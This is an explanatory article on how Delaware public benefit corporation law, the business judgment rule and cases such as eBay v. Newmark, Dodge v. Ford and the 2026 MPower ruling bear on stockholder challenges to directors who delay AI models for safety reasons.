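# How companies' stated public-benefit purposes bear on legal review of safety-driven decisions

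## The legal rules that apply when a board puts safety first

Companies sometimes delay, restrict or withhold a product because they think it is dangerous. Some of these companies have a public purpose in their charter, the founding document that a company files with its home state. In the United States, a company with such a purpose is usually a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that the directors must weigh alongside the stockholders' returns. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, are both Delaware PBCs.

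Suppose such a company has finished an AI model that would earn billions of dollars a year. Its testers find that the model could help an attacker shut down a power grid, and the board votes to hold it back until engineers fix the problem, which may take six months or much longer. A stockholder objects that the directors have thrown away the company's money. The directors reply that they were serving the purpose in the charter.

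No court is known to have ruled on a stockholder's challenge to an AI company's safety decision, meaning a decision to delay, restrict, withhold or stop a product or model for stated safety reasons. Any answer has to come from the statute and from rulings on other kinds of decisions, many of them sales of companies. There is also little experience to draw on, because few public benefit corporations have publicly traded shares, and those that do, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than the AI companies. Ortutay reported in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

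### Who decides, and under which state's law

In a Delaware company, the board of directors manages the business or supervises the people who do. Stockholders elect the directors and vote on a few large matters, such as mergers and changes to the charter, but they cannot order the release of a product. Boards leave most decisions to the officers (the chief executive and other senior managers), so a safety decision may reach the board only when a great deal of money is at stake or company policy requires board review.

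Directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and put the company's benefit ahead of their own or anyone else's. In an ordinary company, that benefit has a fairly narrow meaning. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, trace this meaning to two rulings of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes. Under *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), directors must seek to maximise the company's long-term value for its stockholders. Under *Trados* (2013), they may consider other groups "only instrumentally to advance that end".

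Many safety decisions pass that test. A carmaker that postpones a new model because the brakes fail avoids recalls, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, so its directors can defend the delay as good business. The decision is harder to defend when the harm would fall on strangers and never cost the company money, because the directors of an ordinary company still need some argument that connects caution with long-term value. They are unlikely to find one in the charter, since section 102(a)(3) of the Delaware Code lets a company describe its purpose simply as any lawful activity.

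Delaware law governs these duties because, under a long-standing American rule, the law of the state of incorporation governs a company's internal affairs, including the meaning of its charter and the relations between its directors and stockholders. The State of Delaware's *Facts and Myths*, a web page for the public, gives the example of a Delaware company that operates mines in ten other states. Each state's mining law applies to the mines there, and Delaware law determines what the directors owe the stockholders. Similarly, if an AI company is based in San Francisco but incorporated in Delaware, California can regulate its product, while Delaware law governs its directors' duties. The same page says that 67.7 percent of Fortune 500 companies have Delaware charters, a figure from a 2022 state report, and attributes this to the state's expert judges and predictable law. Delaware collects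 annual taxes from these companies, so its praise of its own courts calls for some caution.

### How closely a court examines a decision

Delaware judges distinguish between what directors ought to do and the test a court applies when someone sues them. Lawyers call this test the standard of review, and the choice of standard often determines the outcome.

| Standard of review | When it applies | What the court examines |
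|---|---|---|
| Business judgment rule | The default for business decisions | The court presumes that the directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the company's interest. The stockholder must rebut the presumption or show waste. |
| Enhanced scrutiny | Sales of control and defences against takeovers | Whether the directors acted reasonably, both in how they decided and in what they chose. |
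| Entire fairness | Most of the board has a personal stake, or a controlling stockholder is on both sides of a deal | Whether the process and the price were fair. The defendants usually have to prove it. |

The business judgment rule reflects a belief that judges are worse than directors at running companies and see each decision with the benefit of hindsight. To overcome the rule, a stockholder needs facts beyond a bad outcome that point to a conflict of interest, bad faith or gross negligence in gathering information.

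A stockholder who cannot show any of that can only claim waste, which is a narrow ground. Waste means an exchange so one-sided that no business person of ordinary, sound judgment could think the company had received adequate value, such as giving away a factory for no reason. Directors who gave up six months of sales in return for a lower risk of catastrophe would almost certainly not commit waste, because a sensible person could approve that exchange even if another would not.

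Enhanced scrutiny applies when directors may be tempted to protect their own positions or favour a particular buyer. The Delaware Supreme Court introduced it in *Unocal* (1985), about takeover defences, and *Revlon* (1986), about a sale of control. Under *Revlon*, directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price reasonably available. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Gadinis argued that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation.

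In *Paramount v. Time* (1989), the Delaware Supreme Court let a board pass up a high offer to pursue its own long-term plan, so directors do not always have to take the highest price. Still, a public benefit corporation (PBC) charter matters most in a sale, because it lets directors weigh what a buyer would do with the business as well as the price. A board would need that freedom much more to refuse to sell an AI company to a buyer who meant to drop its safeguards than to hold back one model.

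Entire fairness is the hardest standard for directors to meet, and a 2025 amendment to section 144 of Delaware's corporation law has made it easier to avoid. Greco and Guarnera explain that section 144 now generally protects a transaction if disinterested directors, acting as a board majority or a committee, approve it in good faith and without gross negligence. Approval by disinterested stockholders also suffices. A deal in which a controlling stockholder takes the company private needs both approvals. Holding back a model is seldom a transaction, so entire fairness would matter mainly if the people behind the delay stood to gain from it, for example by owning part of a competitor.

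Stockholders can challenge a decision even when a committee of outsiders has reviewed it. In October 2026 the Court of Chancery blocked a recapitalization meant to preserve the voting control of the internet company Cloudflare's two founders. The court saw a fair chance that the stockholders could prove the special committee had been trying to placate the founders, according to Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*. Directors who approved a safety decision mainly to please a powerful founder might face a similar accusation.

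Most safety decisions involve neither a sale of the company nor a deal with an insider, so the business judgment rule would cover them even in an ordinary company. That rule gives directors a strong legal position even before a court considers the charter. Public benefit corporation status mainly changes which goals directors may openly pursue.

### Delaware's statute for public benefit corporations

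The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013 and took effect on 1 August that year. The rules are in sections 361 to 368 of the state's corporation law. Under section 361, ordinary company law applies to a PBC except where these sections add to it or depart from it. Under section 368, the PBC rules do not alter the law for ordinary companies, so directors of those companies cannot use the rules in their own defence.

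The legislature at first made it hard for a company to become a PBC or stop being one. An existing company needed the approval of 90 percent of each class of its shares to become a PBC, and a PBC needed two-thirds of each class to give up its purpose. Stockholders who had not voted for a conversion could have the court set a fair value for their shares and receive that amount in cash. By 2020 the vote required to become a PBC had fallen to two-thirds. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2020), which the governor signed on 16 July, cut both thresholds to a simple majority and ended the right to a cash payment for conversions into a PBC.

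The 2020 change made the form easier to adopt and to abandon. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can now remove the public benefit from the charter if the board proposes doing so, unless the charter requires a larger vote. Investors who dislike a board's caution may therefore have more success electing new directors than suing the current ones.

Section 362 of the Delaware Code's current *Public Benefit Corporations* text requires a company's charter to identify one or more specific public benefits. It defines a public benefit as a "positive effect (or reduction of negative effects)" on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. The words in brackets fit safety decisions well, since a company that withholds a dangerous model is reducing a negative effect. The statute also lists scientific and technological effects among its examples.

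Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This purpose is broad enough that a board could cite it to support either a delay or a release, but that breadth also leaves the board with more to explain. The law firm Cooley advises companies to define the benefit precisely, because a vague or aspirational purpose makes it harder to show whose interests the directors considered.

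**The balancing requirement.** Section 365(a) requires directors to manage the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter. Many other states have "constituency statutes" that cover employees, customers and communities, but Cooley notes that these tend to permit directors to consider such groups without requiring it.

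Section 365(a) does not rank or weight the interests that directors must balance, so neither profit nor the public benefit automatically prevails. (OpenAI's charter departs from this on safety and security issues, where its directors must consider only the company's mission.) The section also requires directors to consider people outside the company, separately from the company's stated purpose. Even a PBC whose charter had nothing to do with safety would have to consider the town that depends on the power grid in the example above. The same requirement covers people who would gain from a release, such as patients waiting for a drug that the model might help to discover, so a board that considered only the danger would not have completed the balancing.

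**The safe harbor (section 365(b)).** Section 365(b) largely spares judges from deciding whether a board struck the right balance between, say, a billion dollars and a small chance of a blackout, which they would find very difficult. A director who makes a balancing decision satisfies the fiduciary duties if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A July 2026 ruling about the student lender MPower Financing was the first written decision on PBC directors' duties in a change of control. The court treated the last condition as a question of waste and left it to the stockholders to plead facts showing that the safe harbor did not apply.

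Greco and Guarnera describe the provision as a business judgment rule in statutory form. The match is close but not exact, because the ordinary rule includes good faith and section 365(b) does not list it as a condition. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, wrote in 2014 of protection for a board's "good faith balancing", which suggests that a judge would expect honesty anyway. The safe harbor covers decisions that involve the balancing requirement, so a stockholder could also argue from the text that directors who used safety as a pretext never balanced anything.

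The safe harbor also protects only directors. Section 365(b) covers a chief executive who votes as a director to hold back a model. An officer who made the same decision alone would have to rely on ordinary company law for a defence, because the section's text does not cover conduct as an officer. This gives companies a reason to take expensive safety decisions to the board.

Under section 365(c), a director's stock ownership does not by itself create a conflict of interest in a balancing decision unless it would create one in an ordinary company. Directors of technology companies often own a good deal of stock, and without this rule a stockholder might argue that their holdings alone give them a stake in every decision. Conflicts are a greater concern when a board goes ahead with a release and the directors profit than when it delays a product for safety, because a delay usually loses money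 for directors with large holdings.

Section 365(c) also provides that, absent a conflict of interest, a director's failure to balance properly does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under sections 102(b)(7) and 145. Section 102(b)(7) allows a company's charter to free directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Section 145 allows the company to cover directors' legal costs, generally on condition that they acted in good faith. In 2013 the section 365(c) protection applied only if a company wrote it into its charter. Since 2020 it has applied automatically unless the charter provides otherwise.

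Even if a stockholder proved that a board had balanced competing interests badly enough to lose the safe harbor, directors without a conflict of interest would probably owe no damages if the charter had the usual clause limiting their liability. The stockholder could still ask for a court order, but a judge seems very unlikely to order a company to release an AI model that its own directors believed to be dangerous. No Delaware court appears to have faced such a request.

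Section 366 requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement, at least once every two years, on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. The company does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider review it. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020) contrasts this with the stricter laws of many other states, which require annual public reports or third-party evaluations.

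The weakness is that the board chooses the measure and then applies it to itself. Kreps told Ortutay that people inside the Silicon Valley "bubble" might not ask the right questions about what public benefit means or how to measure it. Gadinis was more hopeful about companies with publicly traded shares, since investors will ask questions and companies will want to answer them. The statement can also help directors in a lawsuit. A board that has told stockholders which test results would lead it to withhold a model can later point to a standard it set before the decision.

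Stockholders also get notice of the arrangement in other ways. Section 364 requires share certificates to identify the company as a PBC, and section 366 requires the same of every notice of a stockholders' meeting. Anthropic described its duty to balance on the first page of its offering document. These disclosures do not take away the right to sue, but they make it hard for a stockholder to claim surprise that the company gave weight to something other than profit.

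### Who may sue

When a company delays a product, the loss in sales falls on the company. A stockholder who wants to recover that loss must normally bring a derivative suit, in which the stockholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Court rules require the stockholder first to ask the board to sue or to show that asking would be futile. Section 327 also requires the stockholder to have owned shares at the time of the decision. It sets no minimum holding, as Open Casebook's *Public Benefit Corporations* points out, so in an ordinary company one share can be enough.

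Section 367 also requires that plaintiffs suing to enforce a PBC's balancing requirement together own at least 2 percent of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the minimum is 2 percent or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less. The 2013 version mentioned only derivative suits. Since 2020 the minimum has covered every type of action, so a stockholder cannot avoid it by suing in a personal capacity.

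For a large listed company the dollar figure is the one that matters. Two percent of a company comes to $2 million when the whole company is worth $100 million, and above that value the $2 million test is always the easier one. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). The calculation at that price is:

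$2,000,000 ÷ $83 = 24,096.4, or about 24,100 shares.

The number of shares needed to sue depends on the market price, because the statute measures their value on the day of the suit. At $120 a share, about 16,700 shares would be enough. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at its first-day closing price, which was 17 percent above the offer price. At the offer price, the company was therefore worth about $1.5 trillion, and a 2 percent stake about $30 billion. An unlisted PBC of the same size would be nearly immune from such suits, since only a handful of investors anywhere could assemble a stake that large. Listing lowers the required stake to an amount that a small fund, or a few wealthy people acting together, can afford.

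An investor who meets the minimum can sue under section 367 whether they think the board too cautious or too reckless. An advocacy group with $2 million to invest could in principle buy shares and then sue over a later release it considered unsafe, though it would still have to overcome the safe harbor. A smaller holder might try to avoid the minimum by alleging something else, such as self-dealing, and the court would then have to decide whether the complaint was really about balancing.

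People who own no stock cannot sue under section 367, so humanity, the beneficiary named in Anthropic's purpose, has no claim under the statute. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to people merely because they would enjoy the charter's public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. Someone injured by a model may have other claims, perhaps for negligence, but cannot ask a court to enforce the charter. The PBC sections also give no public official an enforcement role. Only investors can enforce the directors' duty to balance competing interests, and their own financial interests are among those being balanced.

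A nonprofit has no stockholders, and its directors may not distribute profits to insiders. They owe their duties to the charitable purpose in its charter. A charity's beneficiaries are usually too large or too indefinite a group to sue for themselves, so the state attorney general, acting for the public, is mainly responsible for enforcing those duties. Other directors, and sometimes members, may also sue. A nonprofit board that stopped a promising project for safety reasons would not have to answer to investors, but it might have to satisfy an attorney general that the decision served the charitable purpose.

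An attorney general can act without owning shares and on a complaint from anyone, but has many charities to oversee and may decide to do nothing. Delaware's Section 363 bans mergers between nonprofit corporations and public benefit corporations (PBCs). A nonprofit may still own or control a PBC, as OpenAI's nonprofit does. The attorney general can then question how the nonprofit uses its control, and stockholders with a large enough stake can challenge how the company balances the interests it must consider.

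## craigslist: a public-service mission in an ordinary company (2010)

Three years before Delaware created the public benefit corporation, the two men who ran the classified-advertising site craigslist tried to defend a public-service mission inside an ordinary company. The Court of Chancery rejected that defence in *eBay v. Newmark*. The ruling shows what can happen when directors say openly that they are not trying to maximise profit. It is narrower than its reputation suggests, because nobody asked the court to stop craigslist from offering most of its service for free.

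### How eBay became a minority owner

Craig Newmark started craigslist in 1995 as an email list of events in San Francisco. By 2010 it was the most-used classifieds site in the United States, with about 34 employees in an old Victorian house. Nearly all listings were free. It sold no advertising space and charged only for job postings in some cities and apartment listings in New York. In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, Chandler (2010), head of the Court of Chancery, described craigslist as a for-profit company that largely operated as a community service.

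Until 2004 craigslist had three stockholders: Newmark, the chief executive James Buckmaster, and Phillip Knowlton, who wanted the site to earn more. When the other two resisted, Knowlton looked for a buyer and found eBay, which paid $16 million to Knowlton and $8 million each to Newmark and Buckmaster. Newmark then owned 42.6 percent of the shares, Buckmaster 29 percent and eBay 28.4 percent. Newmark and Buckmaster agreed to vote together in board elections, which gave them control.

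The contract allowed eBay to compete with craigslist in online job listings. If eBay did, it would lose its veto over new shares and harmful charter changes, but it could sell its stake without first offering it to the other two shareholders. In June 2007 eBay launched a rival site, Kijiji, in the United States. Buckmaster asked eBay to sell its craigslist shares, and eBay refused. He and Newmark spent six months consulting lawyers and then, as directors, approved three measures on 1 January 2008.

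| Measure | Effect on eBay | Standard of review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights plan, or "poison pill" | eBay could not sell its whole stake to one buyer | Enhanced scrutiny | The court cancelled it |
| Staggered board, with one of three seats up for election each year | eBay could no longer elect a director on its own | Business judgment rule | The court upheld it |
| One new share for every five on which a stockholder gave craigslist a right of first refusal | eBay had to restrict the sale of its shares or accept a smaller stake | Entire fairness | The court cancelled it |

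A poison pill deters anyone from buying more than a set share of a company by letting the other stockholders buy new shares cheaply, which shrinks the buyer's stake. Under craigslist's plan, this would happen if an outsider acquired 15 percent or if one of the three existing owners bought even 0.01 percent more. The new shares would cost a tiny fraction of a cent each.

The share offer also threatened eBay's place on the board. Under craigslist's cumulative voting, a stockholder could give one candidate all its votes for the three seats. For every 100 shares in the company, eBay had 28.4 × 3 = 85.2 votes. Newmark and Buckmaster had 214.8, or 71.6 for each of three candidates, so eBay was certain of one seat. When eBay declined the offer, its stake fell to 24.9 percent. That gave it 74.7 votes against 75.1 for each rival candidate, just too few to win. Chandler saw evidence that the two directors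 had chosen the ratio to keep eBay from winning a seat.

### Why the culture argument failed

Newmark and Buckmaster said the rights plan would protect craigslist after their deaths. They argued that their heirs might sell to eBay, which would abandon the public-service mission and charge for much more of the site. Because a rights plan, or poison pill, is a takeover defence, Chandler applied enhanced scrutiny. This put the burden on the two men to identify a proper corporate purpose and show that the plan was a reasonable way to serve it.

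They relied on *Paramount v. Time*, in which the Delaware courts had let Time's directors protect the company's journalistic culture against a takeover. Chandler read that case narrowly. He held that a culture did not deserve protection for its own sake, and that promoting interests other than the stockholders' "must lead at some point to value for stockholders".

The directors could have made a business case for the mission. Buckmaster testified that craigslist's success rested on it, and Chandler accepted that free listings probably helped attract the crowds that employers and New York brokers paid to reach. But he regarded giving away a service to attract customers as an ordinary sales tactic, and the directors made no serious attempt to prove that refusing to charge for more of the site increased profits. Their lawyers had written at least four memoranda on whether the measures were legal,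 yet Chandler found no evidence that either director had made an informed comparison of business strategies before adopting the plan.

The directors did convince Chandler that they sincerely believed craigslist should not try to maximise its stockholders' wealth, which hurt their case. Buckmaster had told investors much the same at a 2006 conference, according to Internet News' *Craigslist, eBay at Odds in Court Papers*. Chandler admired the wish to serve communities but held that a for-profit company should not be used for pure philanthropy when another stockholder wanted a return. He wrote that Newmark and Buckmaster, who had chosen that form and accepted millions of dollars from eBay, had a duty to promote the company's value for its stockholders.

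He also decided that the talk of culture was a pretext, and that the two men adopted the plan because they resented Kijiji and wanted to punish eBay. The plan also did not fit the danger they described. While they held a majority, they could keep the listings free whoever owned eBay's shares. The plan made it harder for eBay to sell, but that had little bearing on what might happen to craigslist after the two men died.

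The court upheld the staggered board because the directors gave an ordinary business reason for it, which was to keep a competitor's representative from hearing confidential discussions. This reason was credible because eBay employees had passed craigslist's financial figures to the team preparing Kijiji's American launch. Under the business judgment rule, any rational business purpose was enough, even if the directors could have protected the information in other ways.

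The share offer faced the strictest review because Newmark and Buckmaster had approved new shares for themselves. The terms were formally the same for all three shareholders, but eBay would have had to restrict shares it could otherwise sell freely. Newmark and Buckmaster had already restricted theirs under the 2004 contract, so they gave up much less. Chandler cancelled the offer and the rights plan. He refused to make the directors pay eBay's legal fees because he thought they had honestly believed the measures were lawful.

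### Ford's dividends and the Cubs' lights

The Michigan Supreme Court's *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919) is the classic example of a founder whose public aims counted against him in court. Henry Ford owned 58 percent of his car company, which had a surplus of almost $112 million and nearly $54 million in cash and bonds. He stopped the special dividends that stockholders had come to expect and planned to roughly double the plant, build a smelter and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. The price cut alone meant giving up $48 million a year on 600,000 cars. Ford said he wanted to employ more men and "help them build up their lives and their homes". John and Horace Dodge, brothers who owned a tenth of the shares, sued.

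Ford could have argued that cheaper cars and a larger factory would bring higher profits later. The judges thought the expansion might pay off. But his testimony gave them the impression that he thought the company had made too much money and ought to share it with the public. In an article on the case, Kawaguchi quotes the law professor Todd Henderson calling it "among the worst testimony given by any corporate defendant".

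The court ordered the company to pay a dividend of about $19 million and declared that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". But it allowed the expansion, saying that judges "are not business experts", and left prices to the directors.

Scholars disagree about how much weight the famous sentence on profit should carry. Rhee (2023) calls it a gratuitous remark. Financial History (2022) reads the case as protecting minority stockholders against a dominant owner, and that reading fits the facts better than one that finds a general command to maximise profit. The Michigan decision does not bind Delaware's courts, but Chandler reached a similar result when he refused to let two controlling owners impose their philanthropy on a third.

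The directors won in *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968). Philip Wrigley, the chewing-gum manufacturer who owned 80 percent of the Chicago Cubs baseball club, refused to install lights for night games. William Shlensky, a 27-year-old lawyer with two shares, sued in 1966 to force a change. According to his complaint, as summarised in StudyBuddy Pro's *Shlensky v. Wrigley*, all 19 other major-league teams had scheduled night games, and 932 of the 1,620 games in 1966 took place at night. Wrigley thought of baseball as a daytime sport and worried about disturbing nearby residents, according to a history by the Illinois Courts.

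According to H2O's *Shlensky v. Wrigley*, part of an online casebook, the Cubs were a Delaware corporation, although an Illinois appeals court decided the case. In H2O's summary, the court would not second-guess the board without fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. The judges also supplied a business reason for Wrigley's concern about the neighbourhood: if the area declined, fans might stay away and the ballpark might lose value. Shlensky had not alleged facts showing that night games would earn more than they cost.

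Wrigley had hardly proved that daytime baseball was good for profits, but he didn't have to, because Shlensky had the burden of proof. Newmark and Buckmaster, by contrast, had to justify their poison pill. The type of decision also mattered. The judges let Ford expand his factory and Wrigley keep playing in the afternoon, and no one challenged craigslist's free listings. Courts intervened when a controlling owner withheld cash or restricted another owner's shares. Delaying an AI model is an operating decision, much closer to Wrigley's than to a poison pill.

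### The rule for ordinary Delaware companies today

Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, applied the current Delaware rule to Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The stockholder James McRitchie argued that sensible investors own shares in many companies and therefore depend on the health of the whole economy. He claimed that Meta's directors had a duty not to harm that economy to increase Meta's profits. His complaint cited internal reports that greater use of Instagram worsened body-image problems for one in three teenage girls. It also contrasted the $5 billion that Meta's board said the company had spent on safety with the $44 billion it spent buying back shares in 2021.

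Laster, a judge on the Court of Chancery, dismissed the suit. He held that directors owe their duties to stockholders as owners of the company's stock, not as holders of other investments. He gave the example of a factory that can choose between a cheap, dirty process and a cleaner, more expensive one. The owners keep the extra profit from the cheap process, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from the pollution. Laws against pollution or a tax on it can change that calculation, but the directors' duty to stockholders does not require them to choose the cleaner process.

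The ruling makes it hard to sue an ordinary company for neglecting the public interest. It also limits the reasons directors can give for decisions that put great weight on that interest, though they still have wide freedom to decide what long-term value requires, including on contested public questions.

In 2022 Disney publicly opposed a Florida law restricting classroom teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity, after employees criticised its silence. Florida's legislature then voted to dissolve the special district through which Disney governed its resort. *Disney Investor Sues Company After Unrelenting Attacks Against Florida's Parental Rights Law* (Goins-Phillips, 2022) reports that Kenneth Simeone, a stockholder, sued Disney for internal records about its opposition to the law.

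Delaware stockholders may inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing for which they can show some credible evidence. In *Simeone v. Disney* (2023), the Court of Chancery found no such evidence. Disney's board had discussed the issue and was entitled to treat employees' concerns as relevant to the success of the business. The political consequences did not show that the directors had been disloyal. The case was only about access to documents, but Simeone lost even though access requires far less than proof of wrongdoing.

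### What this means for Google and Meta

Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, develop advanced AI without PBC status. Suppose Alphabet's board delayed a model because it could help someone attack a power grid. The directors could say that an attack would bring lawsuits and new regulation and drive away businesses that buy Google's other services. They could also say that a reputation for careful testing helps win contracts with banks and governments. These predictions would be uncertain, but a court applying the business judgment rule would be very unlikely to reject them.

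Suppose instead that the board recorded that it expected the same delay to lose the company $5 billion, saw no benefit to the company at any point, and was acting purely for the public. A stockholder could then argue that the directors had knowingly pursued something other than the company's interest, which is a form of bad faith and can defeat the business judgment rule. The stockholder might still struggle to win damages or an order to release the model, but the directors would have given up their best defence, much as Ford did on the witness stand.

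Recording a legally accepted reason in the minutes would not always protect directors. Chandler examined the craigslist directors' conduct and concluded that their stated reason was a pretext. A board that really believes a delay protects long-term value can support that belief with evidence from before the decision, such as an estimate of legal liability or a warning from a large customer.

Companies with a dominant founder need particular care. When Laster ruled, Mark Zuckerberg owned 13.6 percent of Meta's equity but held a majority of the votes. Other stockholders could not outvote him, so a lawsuit was one of the few ways they could resist a policy they disliked. If a founder in that position announced that the company would give up profits for the good of humanity, minority stockholders would have an argument very similar to the Dodge brothers'.

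### Whether safety decisions need PBC status

There is a good case that a stated public-benefit purpose usually does not change the outcome of legal review. The legal scholar Sneirson argues that Delaware's court decisions already give directors the freedom that other states provide through constituency statutes. Even Chandler wrote that, under the business judgment rule, courts will not question rational judgments that charitable gifts, higher pay or a particular culture ultimately benefit stockholders. Safety is easier to justify this way than charity, since a serious accident could ruin the company. If a large developer delayed one product by a few months, PBC status would probably make no difference to the result.

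The argument from long-term value weakens as a delay becomes longer and more expensive. If a small developer has one model and enough cash for a year, and its directors hold the model back for two years, the company may fail before it can benefit from its reputation for caution. Directors of an ordinary company would have to release the model, find a buyer or investor willing to wait, or offer a business reason that they did not believe. A PBC's directors could give their actual reason, although they would still have to weigh the stockholders' losses.

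PBC status also changes the legal meaning of executives' public statements. Buckmaster's stated indifference to profit suggested that he was neglecting his duty to stockholders. In a PBC, similar remarks could show that a director took the stated purpose seriously, provided the director had not ignored stockholders altogether. This matters for AI companies, whose leaders often say that safety should come before commercial success.

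An ordinary company can get some of the same protection through its charter. Laster noted that Delaware law allows a charter to limit a company's purposes or powers, or to tailor its directors' duties. A developer could use a charter clause to rule out certain dangerous products without becoming a PBC, but it would need to draft the clause carefully and could not rely on the section 365(b) safe harbor.

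PBC status would have helped craigslist only in part. If the charter had named community service as a purpose, Newmark and Buckmaster could have admitted that they were giving up profit, and Chandler's objection to philanthropy in a for-profit company would have been much weaker. The rights plan would probably still have failed, because Chandler found that they had adopted it to punish eBay and that it did little to protect craigslist's culture. The share offer would still have failed too, because the directors had issued shares to themselves at a lower real cost than eBay would have had to pay.

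## MPower Financing: the first ruling on public benefit directors' duties (2026)

For thirteen years after Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC), its judges wrote almost nothing about what PBC directors owe stockholders, so lawyers relied on the statute and academic articles. On 29 July 2026, a judge on the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against three directors of MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, held that PBC directors who sell control of their company have no duty to seek the highest price above all else. He also explained in detail how the section 365(b) safe harbor works.

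The dispute was over a rescue loan, not safety. The ruling matters to AI companies because directors of a public benefit corporation would probably rely on the same safe harbor if a stockholder sued them for delaying a model.

### The rescue loan

MPower's mission is to give international students the chance to attend college or university in the United States. It raises money from banks and other lenders and has issued more than $600 million in student loans. In October 2024 it hired an investment bank to sell up to $100 million of new shares at more than $20 each, but the effort failed. MPower needed new money to comply with its loan agreements, which required it to hold at least $17 million in cash on 31 January 2025.

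Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, had strong bargaining power. Together they held nearly $109 million of MPower's debt and 25.5 percent of its common stock, and Tilden Park had chosen two of the directors. On 20 January they offered $15 million. On 30 January, one day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million but asked for the right to convert their existing debt into shares at $2.04 each. The final price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in MPower's previous financing round, in July 2021.

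The conversion price determined how much of the company the funds would own. At $2.25 a share, the debt would convert into roughly this many new shares:

$109,000,000 ÷ $2.25 ≈ 48.4 million shares.

At $15.50 the same debt would have converted into about 7 million shares. The conversion would raise the funds' stake from about 25 percent to about 85 percent and cut everyone else's from 74.5 percent to 15 percent. An investor who owned 10 percent of MPower would end up with about 2 percent. But the earlier prices are weak evidence of what the shares were worth in January 2025, because the 2021 figure was more than three years old and MPower had just failed to raise money at $20.

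The board approved the proposal on 31 January but kept the right to look for other offers. Tilden Park's two directors did not vote. In February the board appointed a committee of three directors with no stake in the deal: Robert Partlow, Phillip Riese and Manolo Sanchez. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Gordian Capital, and told Gordian to seek a similar amount of money on terms that would dilute the other stockholders much less. On 6 March the committee opened the company's records to possible investors, who had nine days to make an offer.

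Some of the evidence favoured the stockholders who opposed the deal. MPower's own lawyer and its chief executive both recommended a stockholder vote, and Riese had said in January that stockholders should approve any dilutive deal. In March, owners of more than half the stock wrote to the board to object and ask for a vote. Gordian turned away a group of existing stockholders who offered to raise $20 million. According to the plaintiffs, Gordian also never approached obvious candidates such as the student-loan companies Sallie Mae and Navient.

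The committee approved the deal on 28 March without a vote. MPower borrowed $28.125 million from the funds and gave them the right to name seven directors, a majority of the board. The funds also gained a veto over new shares, new debt, mergers, the hiring and firing of managers, and any bankruptcy filing.

Stockholders who together owned nearly 30 percent of the company sued in August 2025. They accused the committee of breaching its fiduciary duties and the funds of helping it do so.

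### Why PBC directors need not seek the best price

Both sides accepted that the loan amounted to a change of control and that the *Revlon* doctrine would have applied if MPower had been an ordinary company. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) divides the doctrine into two parts. Directors must seek the best value reasonably available to stockholders, and a court uses a form of enhanced scrutiny to examine whether they went about it reasonably.

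Cook considered whether each part could apply to a PBC. He noted that the Delaware Supreme Court had described *Revlon* inconsistently. In 2001 it wrote that the doctrine creates no new type of fiduciary duty, but in 2009 it wrote that there is a single *Revlon* duty, to get stockholders the best price. Cook did not have to resolve the inconsistency, because he held that even if *Revlon* imposes a duty to get the best price, that duty cannot bind PBC directors. Section 365(a) requires them to balance the stockholders' financial interests against two other interests. Even the plaintiffs accepted that the court would have to modify *Revlon* for a PBC.

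Suppose one buyer had offered $60 million for all of MPower and planned to stop lending to students from poorer countries, while another had offered $54 million and planned to keep lending to them. If the offers were otherwise equal, an ordinary company's directors would have to take the $60 million. MPower's directors could accept the lower offer if they had weighed the $6 million that stockholders would lose against the benefit to students. Leo Strine, the former chief justice, made the same point in a 2014 article that Cook quotes, writing that under *Revlon* a board cannot consider which bidder would be the most responsible steward of the business.

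Cook left open whether the second part of *Revlon* applies to a PBC. He wrote that a sale still has "enormous implications" when the company has a public purpose. He suggested that a court might apply "PBC" enhanced scrutiny and ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. This test would be looser than asking whether the judge would have struck the same balance, but stricter than asking whether any sensible person could have approved the decision.

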